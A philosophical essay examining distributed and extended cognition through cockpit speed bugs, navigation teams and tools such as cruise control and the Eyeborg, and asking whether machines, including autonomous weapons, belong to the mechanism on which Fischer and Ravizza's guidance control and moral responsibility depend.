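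About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display. In Hutchins' example it is 121,600 pounds. The cockpit has a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot picks the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists these speeds:

| Wing setting | Speed in knots | Marker on the dial? |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps retracted | 227 | Yes |
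| Slats extended, no flaps | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps at 11 degrees | 155 | No |
| Flaps at 15 degrees | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps at 28 degrees | 142 | No |
| Flaps at 40 degrees | 137 | No |
| Landing speed, flaps at 28 degrees | 132 | No |
| Landing speed, flaps at 40 degrees | 128 | Yes |

One pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the other, who is flying, repeats them. Each pilot sets the four small sliding markers on the edge of their airspeed dial, called speed bugs, to 227, 177, 152 and 128. Later, during a checklist, each pilot compares their markers with the other pilot's and with the card. The captain might then say "set on the left and cross-checked", and the first officer "set on the right and cross-checked".

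As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first marker. The pilot flying sees it getting close and calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. They only need to see that the needle is near the marker and know which wing setting the marker stands for, so neither has to recall the number 227 or read it from the dial.

Another marker, an orange one called the salmon bug, shows the target speed. On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must call out if the speed is more than five knots off. The pilot can check this without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the dial. If the needle points to any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. Nobody designed the base for this use. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar instrument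 on Boeing aircraft told Hutchins that the specification didn't state how wide the base should be.

Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers the speeds because people create a record there, keep it, and later use it to organise what they do. By this definition, remembering includes the card, the spoken numbers and the markers, called speed bugs, as well as whatever the pilots remember themselves. He objects to calling the speed bugs memory aids because they don't improve a pilot's memory. They replace a task that needs memory and arithmetic with judging whether two things are close together.

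Hutchins seems right about the task. It is less clear that we should call the result remembering, because someone could accept every detail and say that the cockpit stores the speeds but only pilots remember anything. The study also doesn't show that the pilots forget the speeds. Hutchins didn't test their memories, and he says that we can't know how long or how well they retain the speeds. They have plenty of chances to learn them while saying them aloud and setting the markers. The example supports the claim that the crew could land safely without being able to recall the speeds.

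The pilots' own memories can still matter when something goes wrong. If a pilot mistakenly picks the card for a much lighter aircraft, all the speeds on it will be too low. Both dials will still match the card and each other, so comparing the markers won't expose the error. Someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it, or notice that the speeds look odd for that aircraft.

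### Crews, gauges and automation

The speed-card example follows a standard procedure, while Hutchins and Tove Klausen's *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996) examines a crew dealing with events as they come. It analyses recordings of a three-person crew in a realistic flight simulator. At one point the crew asks air traffic control for permission to climb. The controller gives the new altitude over the radio, and the crew repeats it back and sets it on an instrument that alerts them as they approach that height. All three can hear the radio, and they know roughly what answer to expect because they know what they asked for. Each therefore has a chance to notice if someone else mishears it. Hutchins and Klausen argue that this overlap in what people hear and expect is a large part of what makes the crew reliable, and that we would miss it if we examined the pilots one at a time.

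Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, mention another crew, in a Boeing 727, whose flight engineer had to explain a fuel leak to the two pilots. He mostly talked and pointed as though the panel in front of him were the fuel system itself. But he also flicked a gauge with his finger to get the needle to move, treating the gauge for that moment as equipment that might be stuck. The pharmacist whose program was stuck on "safe" had no such easy way to test her screen.

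Newer cockpits sometimes removed features that no one realised pilots relied on. Hutchins combined observations in flight with interviews, manuals and his own training on modern airliners, and found that pilots rarely think of their speed as a number. Instead, they look at where the needle is relative to the speeds that matter. When manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital strip, called an airspeed tape, they lost the layout that made this possible. Hollan and colleagues say that this happened in the most advanced cockpits of Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and that the Boeing 737-700 then went back to a copy of the old dial on a digital screen. They blame the design process rather than digital displays themselves, and designed a tape that kept the useful features.

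Hutchins also studied autoflight, the automation that can control an aircraft's speed, height and course. According to UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, the project looked at what pilots know about these systems and how they use that knowledge in flight. It led to a new control panel with a single place where pilots could see what the automation was doing and what it would do next. The team compared this panel with the Boeing 747-400's in a NASA simulator. Hollan and colleagues describe the underlying problem as making the automation's behaviour visible to the pilots. A speed bug stays where one pilot puts it, so the other can check it at a glance. Because autoflight can change what it is doing during the flight, pilots can check each other in the same way only if both can see the change.

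### Choosing the unit of analysis

Hutchins can describe all these cases as cognition because he doesn't start by assuming that cognition happens inside one person. The system that researchers choose to study is their *unit of analysis*, which might be a pilot, a pilot with a dial, or the whole cockpit. Hollan and colleagues say that the individual is sometimes the right unit, but for other purposes is too large or too small. They include something in a cognitive process if it plays a working part in that process, wherever it is.

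In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins first looks at one person using one tool, then widens the unit of analysis to the whole team. He doesn't suggest that the wider description makes the narrower one false. This flexibility suits his purposes, because a researcher may need to study one operator to explain a wrong bearing, but ten people and a chart to explain a correct final position.

The test for reasons-responsiveness can't be so flexible, because moving the boundary of the mechanism can change our conclusion about a person's control, as the pharmacist's case showed. Hutchins shows that wide boundaries can help explain what a group does, but they needn't be the right ones for judging a person. If several boundaries are acceptable, his method gives us no reason to pick one of them for that purpose.

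Hutchins's approach also differs from Clark's. In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Clark says that extended cognition still centres on the human organism, with the brain as the most active part of the process and the person recruiting the notebook or calculator. Hutchins rejects this as a general assumption. In *The Cultural Ecosystem of Human Cognition* (2014), he argues that some cognitive systems have a clear centre, while others have several or none. He also thinks Clark claims that only certain special cases of cognition are extended, whereas distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition, including what happens within a single brain.

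The cockpit evidence partly supports both Hutchins and Clark. Federal rules and airline policies require pilots to use speed cards and markers, and the procedure was developed by many people who will never be on the flight. This fits Hutchins' view that established practices, and not only individual brains, bring people and tools together. But pilots themselves discovered that they could use the salmon bug as a ruler, which is the sort of opportunistic use of a tool that Clark has in mind.

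The ship is harder for Clark to explain because it has no clear centre. All the bearings end up on the chart, but the chart doesn't do anything. The plotter draws the lines, the navigator supervises, and another officer decides where the ship should go. Clark could pick one of these people and treat everyone and everything else as an extension of that person's mind, but there is no obvious reason to prefer the plotter to the navigator. He might reply that the ship has several minds on it, each with its own tools, and that we don't need to add a larger one.

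Clark and Hutchins also treat trust differently. By Clark's standard, which Otto's notebook met, a marker is a poorer candidate for being part of a pilot's mind if the pilot treats it with suspicion. Hutchins counts the pilots' checking of each other's markers as part of how the cockpit remembers, so a marker they treat with suspicion can be just as much a part of its memory. His approach avoids the awkward result that people lose part of a cognitive process by being careful, but only because he does not ask whose mind the process belongs to.

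### Who acts?

Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, disagrees that Hutchins needs a system larger than a person. He argues that the navigation team could just as well be a set of ordinary individual thinkers in an unusual environment. He sees the chart as an external representation for the quartermaster who uses it, rather than an internal one for the ship, and finds nothing in Hutchins's book that looks like a representation that can't be assigned to a single person. He contrasts this with the brain, where explaining what is going on requires ideas that can't be assigned to any particular neuron.

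This resembles the case for embedded cognition, applied to a group. It is a strong objection to the claim that the ship has representations of its own, but a weaker one to the finding about errors. Even if every thought on the bridge belongs to an individual sailor, we still need to know how the sailors were organized to explain why so many mistakes produced so few wrong positions. A system can therefore have a cognitive property that none of its members has, even if it has no thoughts of its own.

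Bruno Latour, reviewing the book in the same symposium, interprets Hutchins in the opposite way. He thinks it makes no sense for any sailor on the *Palau* to say "I compute", because only the team and its tools do that. He also predicts that psychologists won't be persuaded, because he thinks psychology's real function is to put thinking inside an individual mind "endowed with consciousness and responsibility". If he were right, distributed cognition would give little basis for holding any one sailor responsible.

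But the studies don't go that far. An operator who doesn't compute the ship's position still reads a scale, and he can read it carelessly. Hutchins says that the people in the system can't be described entirely in computational terms, and that rank and other social relations affect who talks to whom. His account of the speed cards also depends on duties he takes from rules and manuals, such as the duty of the pilot who isn't flying to prepare the landing data. Following information through the cockpit doesn't show whether these duties are fair, or what someone deserves for neglecting one.

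Suppose again that the pilot picks the wrong card, and the aircraft comes in too slowly and lands short of the runway. An investigator who follows Hutchins can show how the low speeds got from the card to both dials and why the cross-check didn't stop them. The investigator could accurately describe this as a failure of the cockpit's memory or as one pilot's mistake that the other failed to catch. But neither description settles whether the second pilot should have looked at the weight display, or whether the airline should have required it. Calling the cockpit a cognitive system also doesn't settle whether the cockpit itself, rather than the pilots or the airline, did anything it could be held responsible for.

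## Does being part of the thinking make a tool part of the mechanism that grounds responsibility?

Hutchins never claims that a speed card makes a pilot more or less responsible for a landing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, briefly draw a conclusion about human control from research on the extended mind. They cite Clark and Chalmers, among others, for an influential view of the mind as "extended, embedded, and embodied", and conclude that the idea of control over actions "may and should" also apply to artifacts and engineering systems. They add that if we regard autonomous weapons as part of the mechanisms through which people act, guidance control may provide the basis for an account of human control over what those weapons do.

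Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A person has guidance control of an act when it comes from a mechanism that is moderately reasons-responsive and her own.
2. Fischer and Ravizza mostly discuss mechanisms inside one person, but their definition doesn't require this.
3. A person's thinking can have tools among its parts.
4. Autonomous systems, such as weapons and self-driving cars, can be tools of this kind.
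5. If a tool is part of a person's thinking, it is part of the mechanism from which she acts.
6. So the mechanism that we test for guidance control can include an autonomous system.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only what would follow if we regarded such systems as part of the mechanism. They don't assert steps 4 and 5, but without something like those steps, research on notebooks and Tetris couldn't support any conclusion about weapons.

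They adopt guidance control as a starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility", so we don't need to dispute the first step. The claim that a mechanism needn't be inside one person is nearly right. Fischer means little more by "mechanism" than "way", and a way of coming to act could involve a notebook. But Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, describe the mechanism as what leads to a bodily movement, such as squeezing a trigger, and they treat everything after the movement as a separate process. The mechanism therefore has to end when the person moves, though they don't say it has to start inside her. Otto's notebook could be part of the mechanism because he reads it before he sets off for the museum, but a drone that picks its target an hour after launch could not be.

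Philosophers still dispute whether thinking can include tools, and the phrase "extended, embedded, and embodied" covers both sides. Someone who holds the embedded view has no reason yet to count tools as part of the mechanism that grounds responsibility.

It is also doubtful that an autonomous weapon could be part of its commander's thinking. The parity principle seems to allow it, since selecting a target would count as thinking if a person did it in her head. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define an autonomous weapon as one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If the weapon and the commander no longer affect each other after launch, they are not a coupled system in Clark and Chalmers' sense. A driver who watches the road while her car steers is much more like the Tetris player.

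### Thinking that doesn't lead to the act

The fifth step, from a person's thinking to the mechanism she acts from, can fail even if we accept extended cognition. Suppose a tourist converts the price of a rug on her phone, sees that it is a bargain, and buys it. But she had already decided to buy it because her husband loves it, and she would have paid twice as much. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the phone was part of her thinking while she did the sum, but it wasn't part of what led her to buy the rug. People also often do sums in their heads that make no difference to what they do next.

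Some things also contribute to an act without being part of anyone's thinking, such as a beating heart. So we can't work out what the mechanism includes by listing the parts of someone's thinking. In *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, Smart (2022) makes the related point that the trust-and-glue conditions can't settle what belongs to a mechanism, though he allows that they may have a role in arguments about minds. Engineers also have to know what counts as part of a mechanism, and it would make no sense for them to require a piston to trust the crankshaft. Smart uses "mechanism" in a more technical sense than Fischer does, but his point applies to both senses.

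Like Hutchins, Smart lets the boundary of a mechanism depend on what a researcher wants to explain. When someone multiplies large numbers with pen and paper, the paper is part of the mechanism that explains the whole multiplication. But if the researcher wants to explain why she wrote a 7 at a certain moment, the mechanism is inside her and the figures on the page are input. Similarly, the weapon isn't part of the mechanism that explains why a commander's finger pressed a launch button, but it is part of the mechanism that explains why a man died. Which mechanism matters depends on whether we are judging her for the launch or for the death.

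### Part of a system or part of a person

Even if a tool helped to produce an act, the process it belonged to may not have been the person's own. On the *Palau*, the process of working out the ship's position included sailors, sights and charts. Smart accepts that this process was cognitive and that the charts were part of it, but he denies that it was extended cognition, because it wasn't any one sailor's process. He assigns it to the ship. On his view, a chart can be part of a process that the plotter takes part in without being part of the plotter's mind.

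Smart then describes two arrangements. In one, a person uses an AI system to help her with a task. In the other, an AI system uses a person, perhaps by sending her the images it can't classify and building her answers into its own results. Smart thinks the two arrangements could have the same parts, connected in the same way and exchanging the same information, even though the process is the person's in the first and the machine's in the second. If he is right, we could know everything about the parts and their connections and still not know whose process it was.

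Philosophers have tried to settle whose process it is by looking at who created the arrangement, who controls the flow of information in it, or who deserves credit for the result. The last two tests are circular here, because we wanted to know what belongs to a person's mechanism in order to find out whether she had control and was responsible. The first test avoids this problem but gives odd results for people at work. The pharmacist's employer may have chosen and installed the program, but that wouldn't make her checking of prescriptions the employer's thinking.

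### Making a decision and carrying it out

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "decision-making mechanisms through which human agents carry out actions". This phrase conflates helping people decide what to do, as a navigation app does when a driver is choosing a route, with helping them do it, as the car's gearbox does.

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, discusses a similar distinction in research on memory. In one experiment, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept glancing back at it instead of memorising it, and they took much longer when they had to keep their eyes on one spot. The philosopher David Kaplan argued that the eye movements were part of the memory process, because changing the task changes the eye movements and interfering with the eye movements changes the copying. Krickel points out that the same is true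 of the arms, which nobody considers part of memory. Changing the pattern changes how someone's arms move, and holding her arms still stops her from moving the blocks.

Krickel's solution is to vary the task. The experimenters were interested in working memory, the ability to recall information shortly after receiving it, and copying blocks by hand is only one way to show that ability. Someone could instead say where each block should go and let a computer place them. Her arms would no longer be involved, so they are not part of the ability itself. On this test, a part counts as cognitive only if it is involved in every version of the task. Krickel leaves open whether eye movements would pass, because she knows of no study in which blindfolded people copied a pattern by touch.

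By this test, a machine that only carries out a decision is like an arm. A commander could order the same attack through a launch button or over a radio, so neither is part of her decision. But the test is too strict for the pharmacist's program. She could have checked the prescription in a reference book, so the program isn't involved in every version of the task, but what it displayed still helped determine what she did that day. Krickel asks what makes up a general ability in a certain type of person, whereas responsibility depends on what produced one particular act. To judge responsibility, it seems better to ask whether the machine's output reached the person before she acted and affected her choice. If it did, the machine contributed to the decision.

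Autonomous weapons are less like human arms, because selecting a target is something like a decision. But the weapon selects the target after the commander has decided to launch, and a later decision need not be part of an earlier one. When a manager hires someone who then makes a bad purchase, for example, the decision to buy is not part of the decision to hire.

On a more careful version of the fifth step, a tool belongs to the mechanism if it is part of the person's own thinking and helped lead her to the movement in question. The pharmacist's program might qualify, if we accept extended cognition at all, but a weapon in flight wouldn't.

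Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could drop the argument from cognitive science and keep their conclusion as a proposal. Part of their aim is to give engineers requirements to design for, and deciding that weapons should meet conditions modelled on guidance control does not require a theory of the mind. They are probably best read this way. But a weapon could then meet the conditions without being part of anyone's mechanism, and the proposal would still need an explanation of why meeting them makes a person responsible for what the weapon does.

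### The path from the act to its result

In discussing what it takes to own a mechanism, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. They think that, because she knows the result is random, she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for it. That seems right, but the case is awkward for a view that counts tools as part of the mechanism. If we include the coin and hold it fixed at heads, she will do whatever heads stood for, however strong the reasons against it. It is simpler to say that her act was to toss the coin and go along with the result, and that her deliberation about doing so was responsive to reasons.

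Fischer and Ravizza (1998) already have an account of responsibility for the consequences of an act. Their chapter *Responsibility for Consequences* introduces it with the captain of the Exxon Valdez, an oil tanker. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mostly wanted to know who was responsible for the oil slick. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the answer depends on two stages. The mechanism has to respond to reasons, while the outer process, which leads from the bodily movement to an event in the world, only has to be sensitive to what the agent does.

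Fischer and Ravizza gave the exact definition in 1992. Suppose an agent performs an act A, which comes from a mechanism of type M and causes a consequence C through a process of type P. The whole sequence is responsive if there is some other act, A*, for which both of these are true:

1. In some possible scenario, a mechanism of type M operates, the agent has reason to do A*, and she does A*.
2. If she did A*, and a process of type P operated, and no new triggering event occurred, C would not happen.

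A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to C, as a lightning strike might start a fire that destroys a house. It is "new" if it didn't actually occur. The 1998 book sets a stricter condition on the inner mechanism, which has to be moderately reasons-responsive, but it still bases responsibility for consequences on responsibility for actions.

In one of their cases, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan has a weapon that can deflect the missile to a less populated part of the city, though she can't keep it from hitting the city altogether. She deflects it. Her own mechanism is fine, since she would have held fire for a good enough reason. But whatever else she might have done, the missile was already on its way and would have hit Washington somewhere. The outer process isn't sensitive to her action, so she isn't responsible for the fact that the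 city was bombed. She can be responsible for the fact that the missile hit one district and not another, because that did depend on what she did. (She may well deserve praise for it.)

The clause about triggering events covers cases like the one with Frank, the banjo player. In a similar case, Sam shoots a mayor for his own reasons, but an accomplice, Jack, has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. Jack never uses it. Using it would have been a new triggering event, so we leave it out when we ask what would have happened if Sam hadn't fired. The mayor would then have lived, so Sam is responsible for the mayor's death, even though he couldn't have prevented it. Elizabeth's launch, however, really happened, so we have to include it when we judge Joan.

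We can use the theory to judge the results of both the missile and Joan's weapon without treating either machine as part of her mind. Other machines also belong to the outer stage if they operate after the person's last relevant movement, as a sprinkler on a timer does, or an autonomous weapon after launch, however sophisticated it is. The pharmacist's program doesn't belong there, because it ran before she dispensed the drug. An autopilot belongs to both stages. When it moves the aircraft's controls, it is part of the path from the pilot's earlier action to the result, and when its display affects what the pilot does next, it contributes to a new decision. We can divide one machine up this way as long as we keep track of which act we are judging.

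Autonomous machines make it harder to say what counts as the same type of process. In the second condition, the outer process has to operate even though the agent does something else. If we describe the process as "the weapon flies out and attacks what it selects", we have to imagine the weapon flying out although nobody launched it. The victim would then die whatever the commander did, so the commander would not be responsible for the death. We get a sensible answer only if we describe the process more loosely, for example as a weapon that does nothing until its launch control triggers it. Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for identifying types of process, just as they give none for mechanisms. They suggest that this may do no harm if we are unsure about the type of process only where we are also unsure about responsibility. That doesn't seem true here, because most people would say that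 a commander who launched a weapon without caring whom it hit was responsible for the deaths, however we describe the weapon's flight.

The outer stage also requires very little of a machine. If a soldier lays a landmine and it kills a child, the process is sensitive to his action because the child would have lived had he not laid it. A drone that could tell children from combatants would do no better on this test, although most of us would say that a soldier has more control over what the drone does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is meant to capture that difference. Fischer and Ravizza can still say that the choice of weapon affects how much blame a soldier deserves, and that a commander may be excused if she couldn't have foreseen whom a weapon would attack. Both answers depend on what people knew when they acted. For machines that carry out decisions, that knowledge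 seems a better basis for judging responsibility than whether the machine is part of an extended mind.

### Extending control instead of thinking

In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry (2020) defends the idea of a combined human–machine system without relying on extended cognition. Gentry accepts Adams and Aizawa's demand for a criterion but applies it to control instead of cognition. Engineers already describe thermostats as controllers, so finding control in an artifact is much less surprising than finding thought in a notebook.

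Gentry borrows a theory of control that the philosopher Josh Shepherd published in 2014. According to Shepherd, an agent exercises control to a certain degree when these conditions hold:

- Her behaviour matches what she intends to at least that degree.
- Her behaviour is within her normal range, judged over a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances that includes the actual ones.
- Her behaviour comes about in one of the ways that normally produce her successes at that level.

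The match needn't be perfect, since a professional basketball player who narrowly misses a long shot still has plenty of control. The range of circumstances matters because a pitcher who can throw an 80 mph curveball in rain and snow has more control than one who needs perfect weather. The last condition excludes flukes, such as a gust of wind carrying a bad shot into the basket.

Shepherd writes about agents with intentions, but he says in a footnote that an agent's physical constitution could plausibly include tools. Gentry replaces the intention with a goal, which a machine can have because its designers gave it one. Feedback is then what matters. An ordinary toaster runs until its timer stops, however brown the bread is, but one that monitored the browning could adjust itself and so reach the right result in many more circumstances.

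Gentry's two main cases involve feedback of this kind. Caroline is driving to her parents' house along an empty highway with a 65 mph limit, which the police often patrol. She doesn't want to watch her speed for an hour, so she switches on the cruise control. A sports photographer shoots a 100-metre race with a camera that focuses by itself. Its sensor compares two images made by splitting the incoming light. If they don't line up, the camera works out how far to move the lens, moves it and checks again, all in under a second. Gentry gives three criteria for when a person and a machine like this form an extended control system:

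| Criterion | Caroline's cruise control | The photographer's autofocus |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing: the machine gets feedback about what it controls and keeps control by itself | It compares the car's speed with the set speed and adjusts the engine | It compares the two images and adjusts the lens |
| Expectation: the person reasonably expects the machine to produce the right output | She expects the car to stay at about 65 mph | He expects the runners to be in focus |
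| Delegation: the person hands over a subtask that her own aim involves | Avoiding a ticket involves keeping to a steady legal speed | Taking clear pictures involves focusing the lens |

The photographer needn't know how the camera focuses, or even be certain that it will. But if he expected it to shoot fire at his enemies, he couldn't delegate that task to it, because the camera can't do it. Gentry also allows that a machine may change a person's plan, as some satellite navigation systems do when they find a faster route. If the driver expects this, she and the device can still form one system. They don't form one system if the change surprises her, or if the new route has little to do with where she wanted to go.

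These criteria describe quite well how people use such machines, but the control that Shepherd defines isn't guidance control. A basic cruise control will hold a car at 65 mph whether the road ahead is empty or a child has fallen off a bicycle there. It meets Shepherd's conditions very well, yet it doesn't respond at all to the reason for stopping. Caroline may respond by braking, but then her own judgement makes the pair responsive. Gentry wisely remains neutral on whether control in this sense bears on moral responsibility, since none of the three criteria requires anyone or anything to recognise a moral reason.

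### One controller or two?

A critic may also say that Caroline and her cruise control are two interacting controllers rather than one larger controller. Gentry's own description of the camera, in which the photographer controls the autofocus and the autofocus controls the lens, fits this view.

Gentry replies with an idea from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. When an artist carves a piece of marble, gives the result a title and exhibits it, the marble comes to constitute a statue. The marble could have existed without the statue. Baker requires the two things to occupy the same space, which works for statues but not for groups of people. For groups, Robert Wilson therefore suggested requiring instead that the group and its members, taken together, perform the same action. When a corporation buys a competitor, the people who arrange the purchase are together buying it too. In Gentry's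 view, the photographer and his camera similarly constitute a single system while the three criteria hold. The system takes focused pictures, and so do the photographer and camera taken together. When he puts the camera down, the system no longer exists.

However, a taxi ride to the airport also seems to meet all of Gentry's criteria. The driver watches the road and adjusts the steering. The passenger has delegated the driving to him and reasonably expects him to get there, and together they are getting her to the airport. Yet the passenger and the driver are obviously two controllers. Gentry could say that they also form a single system, but then a single system can contain two controllers, and the critic can accept the system and repeat the objection. Gentry also borrows Wilson's idea without endorsing Wilson's account of groups, so the reply shows at best that a single system is possible.

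For responsibility, it matters who the controllers are. Forming a system with the driver doesn't put a passenger at the wheel, and if he runs a red light, we blame him. We can't shift blame to a cruise control in the same way, but its operation still isn't something Caroline does. If she sets it to 80 and gets a fine, she is responsible for setting it, and the car's speed is a consequence that depended on what she set. Fischer and Ravizza's two stages give that result whether we count one controller or two.

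### Knowledge outside the head

Another argument for extended control is based on what a person knows. A clown who tumbles on purpose controls the fall, unlike someone who tumbles out of clumsiness. Many philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, explain the difference by the clown's knowledge of what he is doing. Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, argue that if control depends on knowledge in this way, some of that knowledge may be outside the head.

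They imagine Inga and Otto each driving from New York to Los Angeles, a trip of around 50 hours with stops for sleep and fuel. In Missouri, both stay on Interstate 70, Inga because she has memorised the map and Otto because of his notebook. Both seem to be driving to Los Angeles intentionally, so by Anscombe's principle each must know that they are doing so. This knowledge can't require having the thought in mind the whole way, because people drive home on autopilot, indicating and turning for good reasons without thinking about any of it. So the knowledge must sometimes be stored, ready for use. Inga stores hers in her memory, and if Clark and Chalmers are right about notebooks, Otto can store his on paper.

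Carter and Andrada make a similar argument about know-how. They describe Neil, a colour-blind interior decorator based on the artist Neil Harbisson. The decorator has spent decades using the Eyeborg, a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. He chooses colours for a museum as skilfully as Amy, who sees colours normally. Charles, who is also colour-blind, picks colours at random and happens to get them right. Neil and Amy seem to have chosen their colours intentionally, but Charles doesn't. If acting intentionally requires knowing how, then Neil knows how to match colours, although he couldn't do it with his brain and body alone. Carter and Andrada conclude that his skill depends partly on the device.

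This comes closer to filling the gap between thinking and acting than the original argument about minds did. The tourist's phone was part of thinking that made no difference to her purchase, whereas Otto's notebook and Neil's device help explain why Otto and Neil act intentionally. Each tool is also part of only one person's activity, so the problem of the ship doesn't arise.

But the conclusion depends on two large assumptions, and Carter and Andrada say that they argue for neither. One is that knowledge can extend into tools. The other is that intentional action requires knowledge. A tradition going back to Donald Davidson denies this and holds that an act is intentional if the agent's intention causes it in the right way. Someone who accepts that view could say that Otto intends to reach Los Angeles and uses a notebook to get there, without claiming that any of his knowledge is in the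 notebook. Carter and Andrada also concede that we could coherently treat the Eyeborg as part of the situation in which Neil exercises a skill that is all his own. They think their view better explains what he keeps when he takes the device off, since someone who had never learned to use it would be no worse off without it. That explanation isn't obviously better, because years of practice have also changed Neil's brain.

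Intentional action also differs from responsible action. The pharmacist dispensed the drugs intentionally but didn't intentionally harm the patient, and if she is to blame at all, it is for carelessness. Fischer and Ravizza don't define guidance control in terms of knowing what one is doing, so to connect the argument to their theory, we would have to show that a tool affects which reasons a person can recognise.

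Neil's device does that. Suppose he has to choose a colour for the museum's fire doors, and visitors need to pick them out from the walls. With the Eyeborg working, he can hear that red stands out and that the shade he first considered doesn't. He relies on the device to recognise this reason for choosing red, and it operates before he chooses, as part of how he perceives. If any machine belongs inside a person's mechanism, this one does. What a weapon does after launch has no such role in a commander's choice to launch it.

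## When is a mechanism that includes a machine the person's own?

Neil had worn his Eyeborg for decades, so he knew what its sounds meant. Suppose instead that someone had attached it to his skull while he slept the night before, and that he mistook the new sounds for hunches about colour. The device might lead him to the same good reason for choosing red, but we would hesitate to say that the choice came from a mechanism of his own.

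On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the mechanism is Neil's own only if he has taken responsibility for acting from that kind of mechanism. He does this by coming to see himself, on good evidence, as the source of what he does and a fair target for praise and blame. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, quotes their 1998 book, where they write that people don't take responsibility for all their actions "whatever their source". Someone may take responsibility for acting from practical reasoning or habit without doing so for actions produced by direct stimulation of her brain.

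On a narrow boundary, which leaves out the program, the pharmacist acted from ordinary deliberation, for which she took responsibility long ago. On a wide boundary, which includes it, the answer depends on whether deliberation with a program is a new kind of mechanism. If every new program creates a new kind, she must take responsibility again whenever her employer installs one, and if no program does, she already owns the mechanism whatever program is added to it. Neither answer is believable, so we have to look at her attitude to acting with this program.

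### Trusting a tool and answering for it

Taking responsibility involves beliefs about oneself, so Otto doesn't take responsibility just by automatically endorsing what he finds in his notebook. That endorsement is a belief about the museum. A trainee pharmacist might trust the program on her screen as much as Otto trusts his notebook, and also think that any mistake is the software company's problem. She doesn't accept that anyone may blame her for acting on its output.

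Tossing a coin, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, can involve the opposite combination. Suppose a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients with equal claims to it, and she knowingly lets a coin decide. She doesn't believe that heads shows the first patient to be more deserving, and she only has to trust that the coin is fair. She still has to answer for the result, and she can do so without controlling or predicting it, because she knows what sort of process she is relying on and can accept either result.

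The trainee's attitude seems to give her an easy excuse. If the mechanism includes the program, and she has never accepted blame for acting with it, Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that she isn't responsible. Fischer and Ravizza have some sympathy with this sort of conclusion. In reply to Mele's example of Phil, who doesn't believe in moral responsibility, they say that his behaviour lacks "self-engagement" and compare him to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where the boat goes.

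But unlike someone whose rudder is broken, the trainee is passive only by choice, since she could look the drugs up in a reference book. It makes more sense to judge her decision to dispense without checking, which came from her ordinary deliberation. Drawing the mechanism's boundary wide enough to include the machine would let her avoid responsibility just by refusing to accept it.

### The anti-akrasia chip

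A person might take responsibility for acting with a device and still not be in control. Ovenden (2018) offers such a case as a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement). The agent acts intentionally, through a process that is suitably responsive to reasons and for which she has taken responsibility, yet intuitively she doesn't guide her action.

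We can build a case like this from the example of Matilda, who kept waltzing although she admitted she ought to help her injured mother. Suppose Matilda, ashamed of such lapses, asks a surgeon to implant a chip. The chip detects what she concludes she ought to do and, if her desires conflict with that conclusion, produces the intention to do it. At the next dance she hears that her mother has fallen. She concludes that she ought to go but feels no inclination to. Then she finds herself intending to leave, and she walks off the floor.

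To test the mechanism, we hold Matilda's judgement and the chip fixed and change the reasons. If a neighbour had already been looking after her mother, Matilda would have concluded that she could stay, and the chip would not have intervened. The mechanism reacts to reasons much more reliably than most people do. Matilda also asked for the chip, understands it, and accepts praise and blame for what it leads her to do. She therefore has guidance control by Fischer and Ravizza's definition, but it is hard to say that she guided herself when she got up off the floor.

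It doesn't help to add Todd and Tognazzini's requirement that an agent be able to recognise the reason actually present, because Matilda does recognise it. Fischer and Ravizza could instead treat her departure as a consequence of having the chip implanted. They say something similar about Betty, a deep sleeper who fails to mow the lawn by nine o'clock. Lying motionless isn't an action, so they would treat it as a consequence of something she did earlier, such as setting her alarm for 9:30. But Betty does nothing at nine o'clock, whereas Matilda walks out intentionally. Fischer and Ravizza would have to explain how an intentional act can be a mere consequence of an earlier one.

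They could also require self-engagement, but they understand it in terms of how the agent sees her behaviour, and Matilda sees the chip as her way of being a better daughter. To exclude her, they would need a condition on what she actually contributes when the chip operates. They might require that she could cancel the new intention but lets it stand.

A more promising reply is to question Ovenden's assumption that having guidance control amounts to actually guiding an action. For Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control is the control that responsibility requires, so a counterexample has to show that Matilda isn't responsible for leaving. That is much less obvious, since she planned for exactly this situation. However, the reply weakens the idea's appeal, much of which comes from Fischer's picture of a driver guiding her car. If Matilda has guidance control without guiding anything, the name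 is misleading and the driver is a poor illustration.

### Inside the skull

We can assess all of these replies without knowing that Matilda's chip is inside her head. Location also plays no part in an argument between Fischer and Ravizza and the philosopher Michael Bratman, who imagined a neurosurgeon secretly operating on his brain. Afterwards his desires fit together well, and he keeps them only as long as he continues to have good reasons for them. Bratman says we can criticise the surgeon, but she may still have produced a responsible agent, because the new mechanism responds well to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza appeal instead to the mechanism's history, since they think responsibility requires an earlier process of taking responsibility.

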